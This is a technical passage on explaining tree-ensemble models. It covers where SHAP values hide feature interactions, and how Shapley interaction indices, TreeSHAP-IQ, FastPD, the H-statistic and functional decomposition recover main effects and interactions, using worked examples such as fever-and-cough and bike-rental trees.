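The bars made $x_1$ and $x_3$ look equally important, with $x_2$ and $x_4$ behind them. They did not show that $x_1$ acts alone, that $x_2$ and $x_4$ act only through interactions, or that $x_3$ acts both alone and through interactions. We can calculate exact values if the features are independent and each is either 1 or −1. The last column shows how much the output changes, on average, when a feature switches from one value to the other.

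| Feature | Terms that include it | Mean absolute SHAP value | Average change when switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Main effect | 1.00 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | Pair and triple | 0.67 | 4 |
| $x_3$ | Main effect, pair and triple | 1.08 | 4 |
| $x_4$ | Triple | 0.67 | 4 |

Switching $x_4$ changes the output twice as much as switching $x_1$, but $x_4$ has the shorter bar because it gets only a third of the triple term. Cancellation shortens the bar for $x_2$ further. Its shares of the pair and triple terms have magnitudes 0.5 and 0.67, and in half of all cases they have opposite signs, so their sum has magnitude 0.17.

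Hiabu and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute values of the shares, which prevents cancellation. In this example, $x_2$ would rise to 1.17 and overtake $x_1$, and $x_3$ would rise to 2.17. But $x_4$ would stay at 0.67, because the triple term is still split three ways. They acknowledge that their measure lacks a theoretical justification. They also propose a separate bar for each main effect and interaction, which avoids the splitting but can require many more bars.

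If the features are independent, a bar of exactly zero means that the model ignores the feature. The terms of the decomposition are then uncorrelated, so they can cancel in some cases but not all. A short bar is harder to interpret because it could mean a weak main effect or a small share of a strong interaction.

Averaging also hides differences between people. Okeson and colleagues trained a model to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains had a higher average importance than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43). But capital gains were among the three most important features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours.

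### Measuring what SHAP leaves out

Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a number called a Shapley residual with each SHAP value, as a warning. The calculation treats every subset of the features as a corner of a cube, or of a square if there are two features and a higher-dimensional cube if there are more than three. An edge joins two corners if their subsets differ by one feature, and each edge is labeled with the change in the value function when that feature becomes known. In the fever-and-cough tree, the two edges for fever are labeled 20 and 40, depending on whether cough is already known, while in the additive model with the same explanation, both are labeled 30.

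If a feature has no interactions, all its edges have the same number, which is its SHAP value, and nothing is lost. Otherwise, Kumar and colleagues assign new values to the corners, chosen to minimize the sum of squared errors on the edges. The target is the original change on each of the feature's own edges and zero on all other edges. The feature's SHAP value is the new value at the corner where every feature is known minus the new value at the corner where none is. The errors left on the edges form the residual.

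With two features, the length of the residual is half the size of the pair term. For fever, the length is 10 in the tree and 0 in the additive model, so it distinguishes two models that SHAP cannot. For light in the office example, it is 0.20, five times the size of the SHAP value of −0.04, which would give a reader reason not to dismiss light as unimportant.

A group of features also has a residual, which is zero if no member interacts with a feature outside the group. In $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, both $x_2$ and $x_3$ have nonzero residuals (unless one of them is zero in the case being explained), but the residual for the two together is zero, so they interact only with each other. Groups are necessary to tell models A and B apart, because each single feature's residual has the same length in both. The residual for $x_1$ and $x_2$ together is zero in model A but not in model B.

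The calculation uses every subset of features, so in practice it is limited to about 20 or 30. Kumar and colleagues warn that users may find residuals hard to interpret, and they have not tested whether residuals help people make better decisions. A residual also depends on the value function. With interventional SHAP, it reflects interactions in the model, but if the value function uses conditional averages, correlated features can produce a residual even in an additive model.

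### How far dependence plots help

A single SHAP explanation cannot show interactions, but dependence plots can resolve several of the examples above. Among patients with a fever, the tree's plot for fever has two SHAP values, while the additive model's has only one. In model A, colouring the plot for $x_1$ by $x_2$ separates the dots perfectly, and colouring it by $x_3$ does not separate them at all. In model B, it is the other way round. Some recent papers say more broadly that SHAP cannot show interactions at all. *TT-FSI* (2026) describes interactions as "invisible to standard SHAP analysis", and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) says that individual Shapley values cannot reveal whether features reinforce or duplicate each other.

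Hiabu and colleagues point out that plotting everyone's SHAP values does not correct a misleading explanation for one person. The rejected applicant would still see a SHAP value of zero for gender, even if a plot of all applicants revealed the problem.

People may also overlook what the plots show. In a second study, Okeson and colleagues gave seven of their developers a summary plot, a dependence plot for each feature and the usual bar chart. Most described the model by citing a few features at the top of the bar chart. They became less sure of their answers only after seeing bar charts that ranked the features in other ways. The study was small and focused on rankings rather than interactions, but it suggests that having the right plots is not enough.

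A dependence plot can also show only one partner at a time. It becomes less useful as a feature gains partners, because the vertical spread combines the feature's interactions with all of them. Suppose a model multiplies $x_1$ by the sum of ten other features, all independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. Among cases with $x_1 = 1$, colouring by one partner produces two groups whose average SHAP values for $x_1$ differ by 1. The other nine partners spread the dots within each group with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the two colours overlap heavily and the chosen partner explains only a tenth of the variance.

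Colouring can fail altogether when three features interact. If a model computes $x_1x_2x_3$ from the same kind of features, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is a third of the product. Colouring by either $x_2$ or $x_3$ leaves equal numbers of dots of each colour at $\frac13$ and $-\frac13$. The spread correctly shows that $x_1$ interacts with something, but neither colouring identifies a partner. Real triple interactions are usually less extreme. In an XGBoost model of bike rentals, Hiabu and colleagues found that the interaction between temperature and the hour of the day was stronger on non-working days. Colouring the plot for hour by temperature would mix working and non-working days together. An analyst could plot them separately, but only after suspecting that the distinction matters.

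## Shapley interaction values for pairs and larger groups

SHAP folds every interaction into the values of single features, and colouring a dependence plot is an attempt to separate the interactions out again. Other researchers prefer to keep them separate from the start. They think the problem comes from giving each feature only one number, so they also assign values to pairs and larger groups of features, without changing the trained model.

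### A number for each pair

Lundberg and colleagues did this for tree ensembles with SHAP interaction values. They took the formula from the Shapley interaction index, which the game theorists Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published in 1999. It starts from the difference of differences for features $i$ and $j$ when the model already knows the features in $S$:

$$\delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

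The interaction value is a weighted average of this quantity over every set $S$ of other features:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\delta_{ij}(S).$$

More simply, the pair value $I_{ij}$ is the Shapley value that $i$ would have if $j$ were known from the start, minus the value it would have if $j$ never became known. The main effect of $i$ is its SHAP value minus half of each pair value that involves it, $\phi_i - \frac12\sum_j I_{ij}$. The baseline, the main effects and the pair values then add up to the prediction.

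The fever-and-cough tree has only two features, so $S$ is empty and the average has one term. For a patient with both symptoms, the interaction is $80 - 40 - 40 + 20 = 20$. Each symptom's SHAP value was 30, and subtracting its half of the interaction leaves a main effect of $30 - 10 = 20$. The additive model with the same SHAP values has an interaction of $80 - 50 - 50 + 20 = 0$ and main effects of 30, so the two explanations now differ.

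The tree's interaction is 80, and the 20 is only the pair's part of one prediction. The pair's value is 20 for patients with both symptoms or neither, and −20 for patients with exactly one. Putting these four values into the four-corner formula gives 80. The SHAP library's output is also easy to misread because it splits each pair's value equally between two cells of a square matrix, which has the main effects on its diagonal. The matrix for this patient shows 10 twice.

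Pair values also show cancellations that SHAP values hide. In the office-occupancy tree, light's SHAP value of −0.04 is the sum of a main effect of 0.16 and half of a pair value of −0.40. For the woman whom the imaginary university rejected, gender's SHAP value of 0 is the sum of a main effect of 1 and half of a pair value of −2.

Interaction values for pairs of features can suggest medical hypotheses. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on 10,745 visits by 3,939 people with chronic kidney disease to predict whether their kidneys would fail within four years. The interaction values showed that a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear, was also high. Lundberg and colleagues connect this to the idea that inflammation speeds up the decline of damaged kidneys. The interaction values are consistent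 with that idea but don't test it, because they describe only how the model makes predictions.

### One pair value, two kinds of logic

A pair value gives the strength and sign of an interaction, but not its kind. For a patient with fever and no cough, the fever-and-cough tree gives a score of 0 and a pair value of −20, because fever does not raise the score without a cough. A different tree returns 80 if a patient has either symptom. For a patient with both, the pair value is again $80 - 80 - 80 + 60 = -20$, but this time because each symptom makes the other redundant.

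Oh tested this ambiguity on functions whose logic was known. Interaction values alone had zero accuracy at telling redundancy from switching off, while Oh's own labels were right in about three quarters of these cases. Shapley methods can still provide the missing information. When Oh applied the same labelling rules to Shapley interaction values together with the contribution of the remaining features, the labels were about as accurate as the original ones. The two trees above show why. Cough has a main effect of −20 in the first and 20 in the second, so a reader who looks at the main effects alongside the pair's interaction value can tell the trees apart.

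### Three features at once

Pair values have the same problem as SHAP values when an interaction involves more features than the explanation allows for. Suppose a model computes $x_1x_2x_3$ from independent features that are equally likely to be 1 or −1. When all three equal 1, the output is 1. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is 0, so the model has no main effects and no pair terms.

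SHAP interaction values nevertheless fill in both. For the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$, the set $S$ is either empty or contains $x_3$, and each possibility has weight $\frac12$. The difference of differences is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the pair value is $\frac12$. By symmetry the other two pairs get the same. Each SHAP value is $\frac13$, which leaves a main effect of

$$\tfrac13 - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\right) = -\tfrac16.$$

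The values add up to the correct total, since $3 \times \frac12 - 3 \times \frac16 = 1$. But an analyst would read them as three positive pair interactions, partly offset by three features that each lower the prediction on their own, and the model contains none of these six effects.

The distortion grows with the order of the interaction. For a product of $k$ such features, each pair value is $\frac{1}{k-1}$ and each main effect is $\frac1k - \frac12$. XGBoost's default depth allows interactions of up to six features. At that order, the 15 pair values add up to 3 and the six main effects add up to −2, for an output of 1.

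In this model, the main effect of $x_1$ when $x_1 = 1$ is either $-\frac16$ or $\frac16$, depending on the other two features. A true main effect depends on one feature alone, so if the values are interventional and a plot of main effects has vertical spread, the model must contain interactions of three or more features. The main effect of blood pressure in the mortality model had very little spread, which suggests that such interactions mattered little for that feature, although those values were path-dependent.

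### Indices of higher order

We can also assign interaction values to groups of three features, and to groups of four if necessary. Three indices do this up to a maximum group size that the user chooses, called the order of the explanation. They differ in how they treat interactions among larger groups.

All three satisfy four conditions. Linearity means that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Symmetry means that relabelling the features does not change their values. The dummy condition gives zero to any feature that never affects the output, and to every group that includes it. Efficiency means that all the values, together with the baseline, add up to the prediction. The original index of Grabisch and Roubens satisfies the first three. It also has the recursive property, in which a pair's value is the change in one feature's value when the other becomes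 known. But it fails efficiency. For the three-way product, it assigns $\frac13$ to each feature and $\frac12$ to each pair, a total of 2.5 for an output of 1.

Bordt and von Luxburg introduced n-Shapley values in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* to repair this. At order $n$, a group of $n$ features keeps its value from the original index. A smaller group $S$ gets a corrected value,

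$$\Phi_S^n = \sum_{k=0}^{n-|S|} B_k \sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus S,\; |K| = k} I_{S \cup K},$$

where $I$ is the original index and the $B_k$ are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins $1, -\frac12, \frac16, 0$. They are the coefficients that make the total come out right. Order 1 gives ordinary SHAP values and order 2 gives SHAP interaction values. At order 3, the triple in the example gets its full value of 1, each pair gets $\frac12 - \frac12 \times 1 = 0$, and each main effect gets $\frac13 - \frac12 \times 1 + \frac16 \times 1 = 0$, which matches the model.

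The Shapley-Taylor index instead gives every group below the chosen order exactly its own term in the functional decomposition. Each group at the chosen order gets its own term plus an equal share of every larger term that contains it. At order 2, the three-way product therefore has main effects of zero, and each pair gets $\frac13$.

Faith-Shap approximates the value function by assigning a number to each group of features. The numbers for the groups inside each set of known features should add up as closely as possible to that set's real value, in a weighted least-squares sense, and the match must be exact when no features are known and when all are. For the three-way product at order 2, Faith-Shap gives $\frac12$ for each pair and $-\frac16$ for each main effect, the same as n-Shapley values. With zero, one, two and three features known, the true values are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Faith-Shap's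 numbers add up to 0, $-\frac16$, $\frac16$ and 1, while Shapley-Taylor's add up to 0, 0, $\frac13$ and 1. The negative main effects reduce the squared error at two known features by more than they add at one, so Faith-Shap's total squared error is half of Shapley-Taylor's.

With a fourth feature in the product, all three indices disagree. These are their values at order 2 when every feature equals 1:

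| Index | Pairs, three features | Main effects, three features | Pairs, four features | Main effects, four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley (SHAP interaction values) | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/4 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | 3/10 | −1/5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

Shapley-Taylor seems safest for someone who mainly wants trustworthy main effects, since these do not change as the order increases. But its pair values are no more reliable than those of the other indices, because at order 2 they also include the effects of interactions among three or more features. At order 2, no index in the table can show that the interaction involves more than two features.

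### When an explanation recovers the model

The indices agree once the order is high enough. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that if a model is a sum of terms with at most $n$ features each, then n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order $n$ all equal the terms of the model's functional decomposition. This is because each index sets a group's value to the group's own term plus a weighted share of terms with more than $n$ features, and such a model has no terms that large.

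The theorem holds for interventional SHAP however strongly the features depend on each other, but for a value function that uses conditional averages, it holds only if the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg show why with the model $x_1 + x_2$, where the features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. With conditional averages, the decomposition contains a pair term of $-\rho(x_1 + x_2)$. If the correlation is 0.5 and both features equal 1, each main effect is 1.5 and the pair value is −1, although the model only adds the two features.

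The theorem does not cover TreeSHAP's path-dependent value function either. In the example with correlated symptoms, a patient with both symptoms has a path-dependent pair value of −3, even though the tree is additive. Where the theorem does hold, an index recovers only one of many decompositions, the one that matches the value function.

For tree ensembles, the theorem means that tree depth sets an upper limit on the interaction order needed for a complete description. Trees of depth 2 cannot contain interactions of more than two features, so interventional SHAP interaction values describe such an ensemble completely. The 2019 mortality model had trees of depth up to 4, so its published pair values may include shares of three- and four-feature interactions. XGBoost's default depth is 6, so a model that uses it could need interactions up to order 6. In practice, many models stay well below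 the limit.

Plots can also show interactions separating as the order increases. Bordt and von Luxburg plotted the contribution of age in a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts income from ten features of US census data. The classifier is not a tree ensemble, but the same principle applies. At order 1 the points formed a wide band, which narrowed at orders 2 and 4. At order 10 the points lay on a single curve.

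### How TreeSHAP-IQ works

Calculating any of these indices directly requires the value of every subset of features. TreeSHAP-IQ, which Muschalik and colleagues introduced in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, avoids this for trees by extending the leaf-by-leaf method behind TreeSHAP.

As in TreeSHAP, each feature $j$ that becomes known multiplies a leaf's contribution by a factor $q_j$, which is 0 if the patient fails one of that feature's tests on the path. Since the features only multiply, the difference of differences for a group $S$ splits into one bracket per member:

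$$\delta_S(T) = R_T \prod_{j \in S} (q_j - 1),$$

where $R_T$ is the leaf's contribution when the features in $T$ are known. In the fever-and-cough tree, the leaf for both symptoms contributes 20 at the start, and both factors are 2. The pair value is $20 \times (2-1) \times (2-1) = 20$, and the other leaves contribute nothing because their value is 0. A feature that is not on the path has a factor of 1, so its bracket is zero, and the algorithm can skip that leaf for every group that includes the feature.

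The last step is to average $R_T$ over the sets $T$ of other features. Like TreeSHAP, the algorithm keeps one total for each set size. It stores these totals as the coefficients of a polynomial in $y$, $R_\emptyset \prod_j (q_j + y)$. To find a group's value, it divides out the factors of the group's members, applies the Shapley weights to the coefficients of the quotient, and multiplies the result by the brackets.

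The three-way product can be written as a tree of depth 3 with eight leaves, each with a value of 1 or −1 and an eighth of the data. To calculate the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ when all features equal 1, we can start with the leaf where all three tests succeed. Its initial contribution is $\frac18$ and both brackets are 1. The third feature has a factor of 1 when unknown and 2 when known. These cases have equal weight, so the average factor is 1.5 and the leaf adds 0.1875. The neighbouring leaf, where $x_3 = -1$, has a value of −1 and factors of 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so it subtracts 0.0625. Together the two leaves add 0.125. Each of the other three combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ also adds 0.125, which gives the total of $\frac12$ found earlier.

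In practice the algorithm goes through each tree once rather than handling the leaves separately. At every split, it updates the groups that contain the feature just tested. It can skip any group with a member that has not yet appeared on the path. If a path tests the same feature twice, the algorithm subtracts the first test's contribution before adding the new amount.

For groups of size $s$, the cost of one explanation is

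$$O\!\left(T L D \binom{M-1}{s-1}\right),$$

with $T$ trees of up to $L$ leaves and depth $D$, and $M$ features. The binomial factor counts the groups that include a given feature. With 20 features, it is 19 for pairs and 171 for triples. Memory also grows, since the algorithm stores polynomials for every group.

Muschalik and colleagues compared the running time with a naive calculation on seven datasets, and reported the speed-up to the nearest power of ten:

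| Dataset | Features | Subsets of features | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 8 | 256 | 1 |
| Titanic | 9 | 512 | 10 |
| COMPAS | 11 | 2,048 | 100 |
| Bike rentals | 12 | 4,096 | 10 |
| Adult census | 14 | 16,384 | 1,000 |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 65,536 | 1,000 |
| German Credit | 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,000 |

Avoiding a check of every subset gains nothing with eight features, because 256 subsets are quick to check. The advantage grows with more features because each new one doubles the number of subsets.

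In the California example, adding second-order interactions changed the interpretation of an XGBoost model's house price prediction. Ordinary SHAP values gave a large contribution to one district's longitude, which relates to its distance from the ocean, and a positive one to its latitude. At order 2, most of the latitude's contribution moved to the pair of latitude and longitude. This suggests that the model was responding to the exact location, and that being further north or south mattered little by itself. The interpretation is convincing because a location needs two coordinates. The size of the pair value is less certain, because the two coordinates are strongly correlated in California and TreeSHAP-IQ used path-dependent values.

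The German Credit dataset is used to classify loan applicants as good or bad risks. For one applicant, the lack of a checking account had a strong effect on its own. The loan amount mattered only through its pairwise interactions, which were positive with the instalment rate and negative with the duration. Opposing interactions like these can shrink a feature's single SHAP value towards zero. For another prediction from the same dataset, Muschalik and colleagues calculated the interactions for every group of up to seven features. The effects had faded by groups of five and were almost absent for groups of six and seven.

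The algorithm also works, with different weights, for the Shapley-Taylor index and most other indices in this family. Faith-Shap is a partial exception, because a suitable formula was available only for groups of the maximum size considered. Users can run TreeSHAP-IQ through shapiq, an open-source library. According to Oh, shapiq also calculates or approximates these indices for models other than trees.

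### Faster and interventional versions

TreeSHAP-IQ slows down as the number of features in the dataset grows, even if each path tests only a few of them. Wettenstein and colleagues removed most of this dependence with Quadrature-TreeSHAP. It calculates the group's value when each of the other features is known with probability $p$, then averages over all $p$ from 0 to 1. In the example above, the third feature's factor becomes $1 + p(2-1)$, which averages to the same 1.5. The running time now depends on the number of different features on a path, which is often far smaller than the number in the dataset.

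The speedup is largest for big groups. Wettenstein and colleagues timed both methods on a forest-cover dataset with 54 features. When explaining one case, their method was 12 times as fast for pairs and about 1,200 times as fast for groups of six. For triples, on five models from two datasets, it was 19 to 26 times as fast. It also makes pairwise interactions feasible to compute in datasets with many features. On a large model of clothing images with 784 features, XGBoost's previous method did not finish 100 explanations in ten minutes, while the new one took 13 seconds. On graphics cards, the older method was still faster for three of 11 models.

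Wettenstein and colleagues wrote the code for groups larger than pairs only in Python, as an experiment. All of these values are path-dependent, so the recovery theorem does not cover them, however quickly they are computed.

Interventional values require a comparison with each row of a reference dataset. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extended an earlier algorithm by Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci for computing these values. For a given reference row, an input reaches a leaf only if certain features take the patient's values and certain others take the reference row's. The leaf's contribution to a group then depends only on how many features are of each kind, so a short formula replaces the sum over subsets.

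In the fever-and-cough tree, a patient who has both symptoms can be compared with four equally common kinds of reference patient. If the reference patient has neither symptom, the score reaches 80 only when both of the first patient's symptoms are known, so the pair value is 80. If the reference patient has only fever or only cough, only the other symptom can change the score, so the pair value is 0. If the reference patient has both, neither symptom changes the score, and the pair value is also 0. The average is therefore 20, as before.

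For each reference row, the time per group is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. The method covers up to ten indices, including Faith-Shap at every order. Thies and colleagues mainly wanted to approximate interactions in other models, such as neural networks, by fitting XGBoost to those models' value functions, but the calculation is exact when applied directly to a tree ensemble. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data by integrating Bayesian regression* (2025) gives an explicit formula for the interventional pair values of a single rule. The formula also applies to trees, since a tree is a sum of leaf rules.

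"Exact" here means exact for the reference rows used. A different sample would give somewhat different values, especially for large groups. Bordt and von Luxburg showed this with a nearest-neighbour classifier for commuting times, where interactions of orders 4 and 5 that appeared with 500 reference rows disappeared with 5,000. Many of the smallest terms were still imprecise with 5,000 rows, but the overall picture hardly changed with all 133,549.

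### Too many numbers to read

The remaining problem is the length of the explanation. The German Credit model has 20 features, which form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Even if the explanation stops at order 5, where the effects faded in the example, it can include up to 21,699 groups for one applicant. The 79 features in the mortality data form 3,081 pairs and 79,079 triples.

These lists are shorter for trees, because a group's value is zero unless all its members appear together on some path. Thies and colleagues put the limit for one tree at its number of leaves times the number of groups that can be formed from the features on a path. A tree of depth 6 with 64 leaves has at most 960 nonzero pairs, whether the dataset has 50 features or 5,000. But a boosted model has hundreds or thousands of trees, and each may combine different features.

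Plots can shorten the list of interaction values only by leaving something out. A network plot draws each feature as a point and each pair as a line, with thicker lines for stronger interactions, but it has no obvious place for triples. A waterfall chart can include triples but shows only the largest terms. Bordt and von Luxburg suggest dividing each interaction equally among its features and stacking the shares in one bar per feature, with a colour for each interaction order. Their chart shows how complex a prediction is, but they acknowledge that it generally cannot show which features interact, information that a summary plot also loses.

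Correct interaction values may not help readers understand a model better. Muschalik and colleagues describe their charts as easy to understand, but they did not test them with readers. They call for user studies on whether including larger groups in an explanation improves people's understanding. Lundberg and colleagues compared explanations with human judgement in 12 scenarios based on simple models. Shapley values agreed with the consensus in all of them, but the scenarios only concerned credit for single features. Agreeing on how to divide credit between fever and cough is much easier than making sense of a few hundred pair values, some of which may be parts of a larger interaction.

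## Reading main effects and interactions out of a fitted ensemble

Shapley interaction values explain one prediction at a time, so an analyst needs thousands of them to see how a model treats two features together. Some researchers instead extract the terms of the functional decomposition, each of which is a function that an analyst can plot once for the whole model. The term for hour and temperature, for example, has the same value for every case with that hour and temperature. Extracting the terms is feasible for a tree ensemble because it is a sum of trees, and each shallow tree uses only a few features.

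### Partial dependence

The building block is partial dependence, the model's average prediction when we fix some features and let the others vary as they do in the data. For a set of features $S$ and $N$ rows of data, it is

$$F_S(x_S) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N F(x_S, x_{i \setminus S}).$$

To compute the partial dependence on a set of features $S$, we overwrite those features with the chosen values in every row, leave the other features alone, and average the predictions. Interventional SHAP uses the same average as its value function.

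Consider a small tree that predicts how many bikes people rent in an hour. It splits first on whether the day is a working day and then, in both branches, on whether the hour is a rush hour. Suppose 70% of days are working days and every day has six rush hours, so the two features are independent.

| | Rush hour | Other hour | Average over hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day | 400 | 100 | 175 |
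| Day off | 100 | 200 | 175 |
| Average over days | 310 | 130 | 175 |

The margins of the table are the partial dependences of the single features. A working day adds 300 rentals in a rush hour and removes 100 at other times, but a partial dependence plot for working day would be flat at 175, as if the feature had no effect.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu turned partial dependence into a test for interactions. If two features do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of the two single ones, once we shift all three to average zero. The H-statistic measures how far this fails:

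$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[F_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2}.$$

$H^2$ is the share of the variance in the joint partial dependence that the two single-feature partial dependences do not account for. The bike tree's predictions have a variance of 12,375. Hour alone accounts for 6,075 of this and working day alone for none, which leaves 6,300, so $H^2$ is 6,300/12,375, or 0.51.

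Another version of the statistic measures the interaction between one feature and all the others together. An analyst can use it to find which features interact, then use the pair version to find which features they interact with. A triple version can then check whether three features interact jointly.

Chance alone can create interactions in a trained model, so Friedman and Popescu also estimate how large each statistic would be if the data contained none. They fit a model with only main effects, shuffle its errors among the cases to create artificial outcomes, retrain the full model on these outcomes and compute the statistic again. They repeat this ten times and subtract the average from the original value. In a test on simulated data with 100 features, of which only eight affected the outcome, the procedure pointed only to the two interactions they had built in, one among three features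 and one between two others.

Without this correction, the H-statistic can be badly misleading when main effects are weak. If a model uses two independent, zero-mean features only in the term $0.01\,x_1x_2$, then $H^2$ is 1 because the interaction accounts for all of their joint effect, even though that effect is tiny.

This happens with trained models too. A common benchmark, also due to Friedman, generates outcomes from

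$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5$$

plus random noise, and adds further features that have no effect. The only interaction is between $x_1$ and $x_2$. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes a boosted model of these data in which the H-statistic was highest for two pairs of irrelevant features, $x_8$ with $x_9$ and $x_7$ with $x_{10}$. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports many such false interactions in a random forest. Most of them disappeared without the denominator, because the statistic then measures the size of an interaction instead of its share. Friedman and Popescu had suggested a similar fix, which is to divide by the variance of the whole model.

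Neither fix helps with correlated features. In the same random forest study, the version without the denominator still showed a moderate interaction between $x_4$ and $x_5$ when the two were correlated, although their true effects are additive. This may be because the forest itself learned a false interaction, since a tree can use one feature in place of another correlated with it. Partial dependence can also mislead by itself, because its averages include predictions for combinations of feature values that the data do not contain. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that the H-statistic inherits this problem.

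Friedman and Popescu address this problem by changing the training. When a tree chooses its next split, they give a bonus to features already used on the same path, which discourages the tree from bringing in a correlated substitute. This may produce a better model, but it cannot help someone who has to explain an existing one.

According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), nobody has established what counts as a strong or weak value of the statistic, which can also exceed 1 and can be unstable when analysts compute it from a sample of the data to save time. Even an exact value is only one number per pair, so we cannot learn from the bike tree's 0.51 that working days raise rentals in rush hours and lower them at other times.

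### Separating the terms

A plot of the joint partial dependence does show that pattern, but it mixes the interaction with the main effects. Hiabu and colleagues separate them using what they call the marginal identification rule. Write $f_T$ for the term that depends on the features in $T$, and $p_S$ for the distribution of the features in $S$. The rule requires, for every set $S$,

$$\sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} \int f_T(x_T)\, p_S(x_S)\, dx_S = 0.$$

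In other words, if we average the model over the features in $S$, all the terms that involve those features must cancel out together, and the other terms remain unchanged. Hiabu and colleagues prove that exactly one decomposition satisfies the rule:

$$f_S(x_S) = \sum_{V \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |V|}\, F_V(x_V).$$

This is an inclusion-exclusion formula. For a pair, it is the difference of differences, with partial dependence as the value function. For a triple, we take the joint partial dependence, subtract the partial dependences of the three pairs, add back those of the three single features, and subtract the mean.

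In the bike tree, the constant is 175. The main effect of the hour is $310 - 175 = 135$ in a rush hour and $130 - 175 = -45$ otherwise, and the main effect of working day is zero. For a rush hour on a working day, the pair term is $400 - 310 - 175 + 175 = 90$. The full pair term is:

| | Rush hour | Other hour |
|---|---|---|
| Working day | 90 | −30 |
| Day off | −210 | 70 |

The terms add up to the tree's predictions. For a rush hour on a day off, for example, $175 + 135 + 0 - 210 = 100$. The rarest combination has the largest number in the table. Most days are working days, so the main effect of the hour mainly reflects the working-day pattern, and the pair term has to make a large correction for days off.

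Partial dependence plots of single features omit this interaction, while SHAP assigns half of it to each feature. On a day off, the working-day feature has a SHAP value of −105 during rush hour and 35 at other times, even though its main effect is zero.

### Working tree by tree

The formula requires a partial dependence for every subset of features, which is impossible to compute for a large model. But decomposing the whole ensemble gives the same result as decomposing each tree separately and adding up the matching terms. A tree of depth 2 has at most three splits, so it uses at most three features, which form seven non-empty subsets. An ensemble of 1,000 such trees therefore requires at most 7,000 small calculations, however many features the data have. Each calculation averages over at most three features, so it requires only their joint distribution.

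Hiabu and colleagues' original algorithm for XGBoost, in the glex package, goes through each tree once and calculates the result for every subset of the tree's features. It averages over features using the same branch-share shortcut as path-dependent TreeSHAP, so the results differ from the partial dependences in the formula when features are correlated.

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) proves that the shortcut's error can persist however much data the analyst has. It also proves that the shortcut can give different SHAP values for two trees that make identical predictions, which makes those values hard to defend as a description of the model.

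Their replacement, FastPD, first sends a sample of background data through the tree. At each leaf, it records which rows would arrive without the tests on a given subset of features, and repeats this for every subset of the features on the path. Suppose we send 1,000 rows through the bike tree and 175 reach the leaf for rush hours on working days. Without the tests on the hour, that leaf would receive all 700 rows from working days, and the rush-hour leaf for days off would receive the other 300. The partial dependence for a rush hour is then $0.7 \times 400 + 0.3 \times 100 = 310$.

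FastPD can reuse these counts for every case, so it does not need to compare each case with each background row. Liu and colleagues timed it on an XGBoost model with 20 trees of depth 5, using 8,000 cases that also served as background data. FastPD computed every partial dependence function in 1.26 seconds. Two methods that compare every case with every row took about five minutes and almost four hours, and the faster of the two produced only SHAP values.

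The difference between FastPD and the branch-share shortcut also matters for real data. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost models on 96 benchmark datasets and compared the importance of the leading terms. The shortcut was off by more than 30% in 33 datasets, while FastPD with only 100 background rows was off by that much in nine. For a model of census incomes, FastPD estimated that the term for age and family relationship slightly raised the predictions for husbands of prime working age, while the shortcut estimated no effect.

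According to PlantedML, glex now computes partial dependences exactly. *Package 'glex'* (Wright, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a November version that extracts terms of any order, along with SHAP values. When an analyst splits a categorical feature into several yes/no columns, those columns can appear to interact with each other. PlantedML explains that glex users can now merge the columns' terms so that the columns count as one feature.

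### Bike rentals by hour, temperature and day

Hiabu and colleagues applied their method to an XGBoost model trained on real bike rental data. The main effect of the hour peaked at the morning and afternoon commuting times, and higher temperatures increased predicted rentals. Working day had no visible main effect, much as in the small tree above.

The pair terms showed a strong interaction between working day and hour. Working days added rentals in the morning and reduced them at night and around noon. Temperature mattered slightly more in the afternoon and on days off. A separate term represented the three-way pattern mentioned earlier, in which hour and temperature interact more strongly on days off.

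Pairwise SHAP interaction values could not have shown this last effect separately, because they divide every three-way term among its pairs. An analyst would have seen somewhat different values for hour and temperature on different days, without knowing why. In the decomposition, the three-way term has its own plots, one for working days and one for days off.

The interaction between hour and working day is the most reliable of these results. Every day has the same 24 hours, so the two features are nearly independent and the branch-share shortcut should cause little error. Temperature varies with the hour, so the terms that include it are less certain.

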